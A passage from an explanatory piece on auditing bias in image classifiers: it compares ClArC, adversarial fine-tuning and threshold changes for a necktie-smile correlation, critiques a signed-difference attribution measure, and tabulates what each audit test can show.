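ClArC methods, which remove a concept from the network's internal representation, shifted the evidence away from the necktie most visibly. They also made the network fairer but somewhat less accurate. Fine-tuning against a second network trained to detect the necktie from the first network's output also improved fairness. The average maps looked only modestly different, but the scores for the rectangle clearly improved. A third approach changed only the score threshold for predicting a smile. This improved fairness in most settings but left the maps unchanged, because it did not alter the network.

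Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that when a network's evidence moves away from an attribute, fairness improves, and vice versa. Their own threshold result is an exception, because the network became fairer while still using the necktie. An auditor who looked only at the maps would have concluded that nothing had improved. An auditor could also make the opposite mistake if a network switched from the necktie to the collar or a short haircut, because the rectangle would look clean while the gap remained.

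Their measures for the rectangle can also mislead if the scores keep their signs. One measure subtracts the score after debiasing from the score before. If the necktie's score goes from −0.5 to 0, the network has stopped using the necktie, but the difference is −0.5, which by their definition means the necktie has become more important. Comparing absolute values would avoid this.

The table matches the tests to the three claims that somebody might make when they say a class-level summary exposes a bias.

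| Test | The labels are correlated | The model relies on the feature | A group suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting labels | Shows it | Cannot show it | Cannot show it |
| Searching the pictures for concepts | Extends the count to unlabelled features | Cannot show it | Only by supplying groups to compare |
| Scoring a named concept | Cannot show it | Suggests it, if the example pictures isolate the concept | Cannot show it |
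| Ranking concepts by their role in errors | Cannot show it | Suggests it, and removing the concept tests it | Only if accuracy by group is also measured |
| Generating pictures and words for a class | Cannot show it | Suggests it, unless the generator makes the same association | Cannot show it |
| Inserting or editing the feature | Cannot show it | Shows it, if a control edit has less effect | Shows which way answers change, but not how many people this affects |
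| Comparing accuracy by group | Cannot show it | Suggests it | Shows it, if the group is large enough and its labels are right |
| Retraining with a weaker correlation | Shows whether the correlation matters to the model | Shows it, if the effect of an edit shrinks | Shows whether the gap closes |
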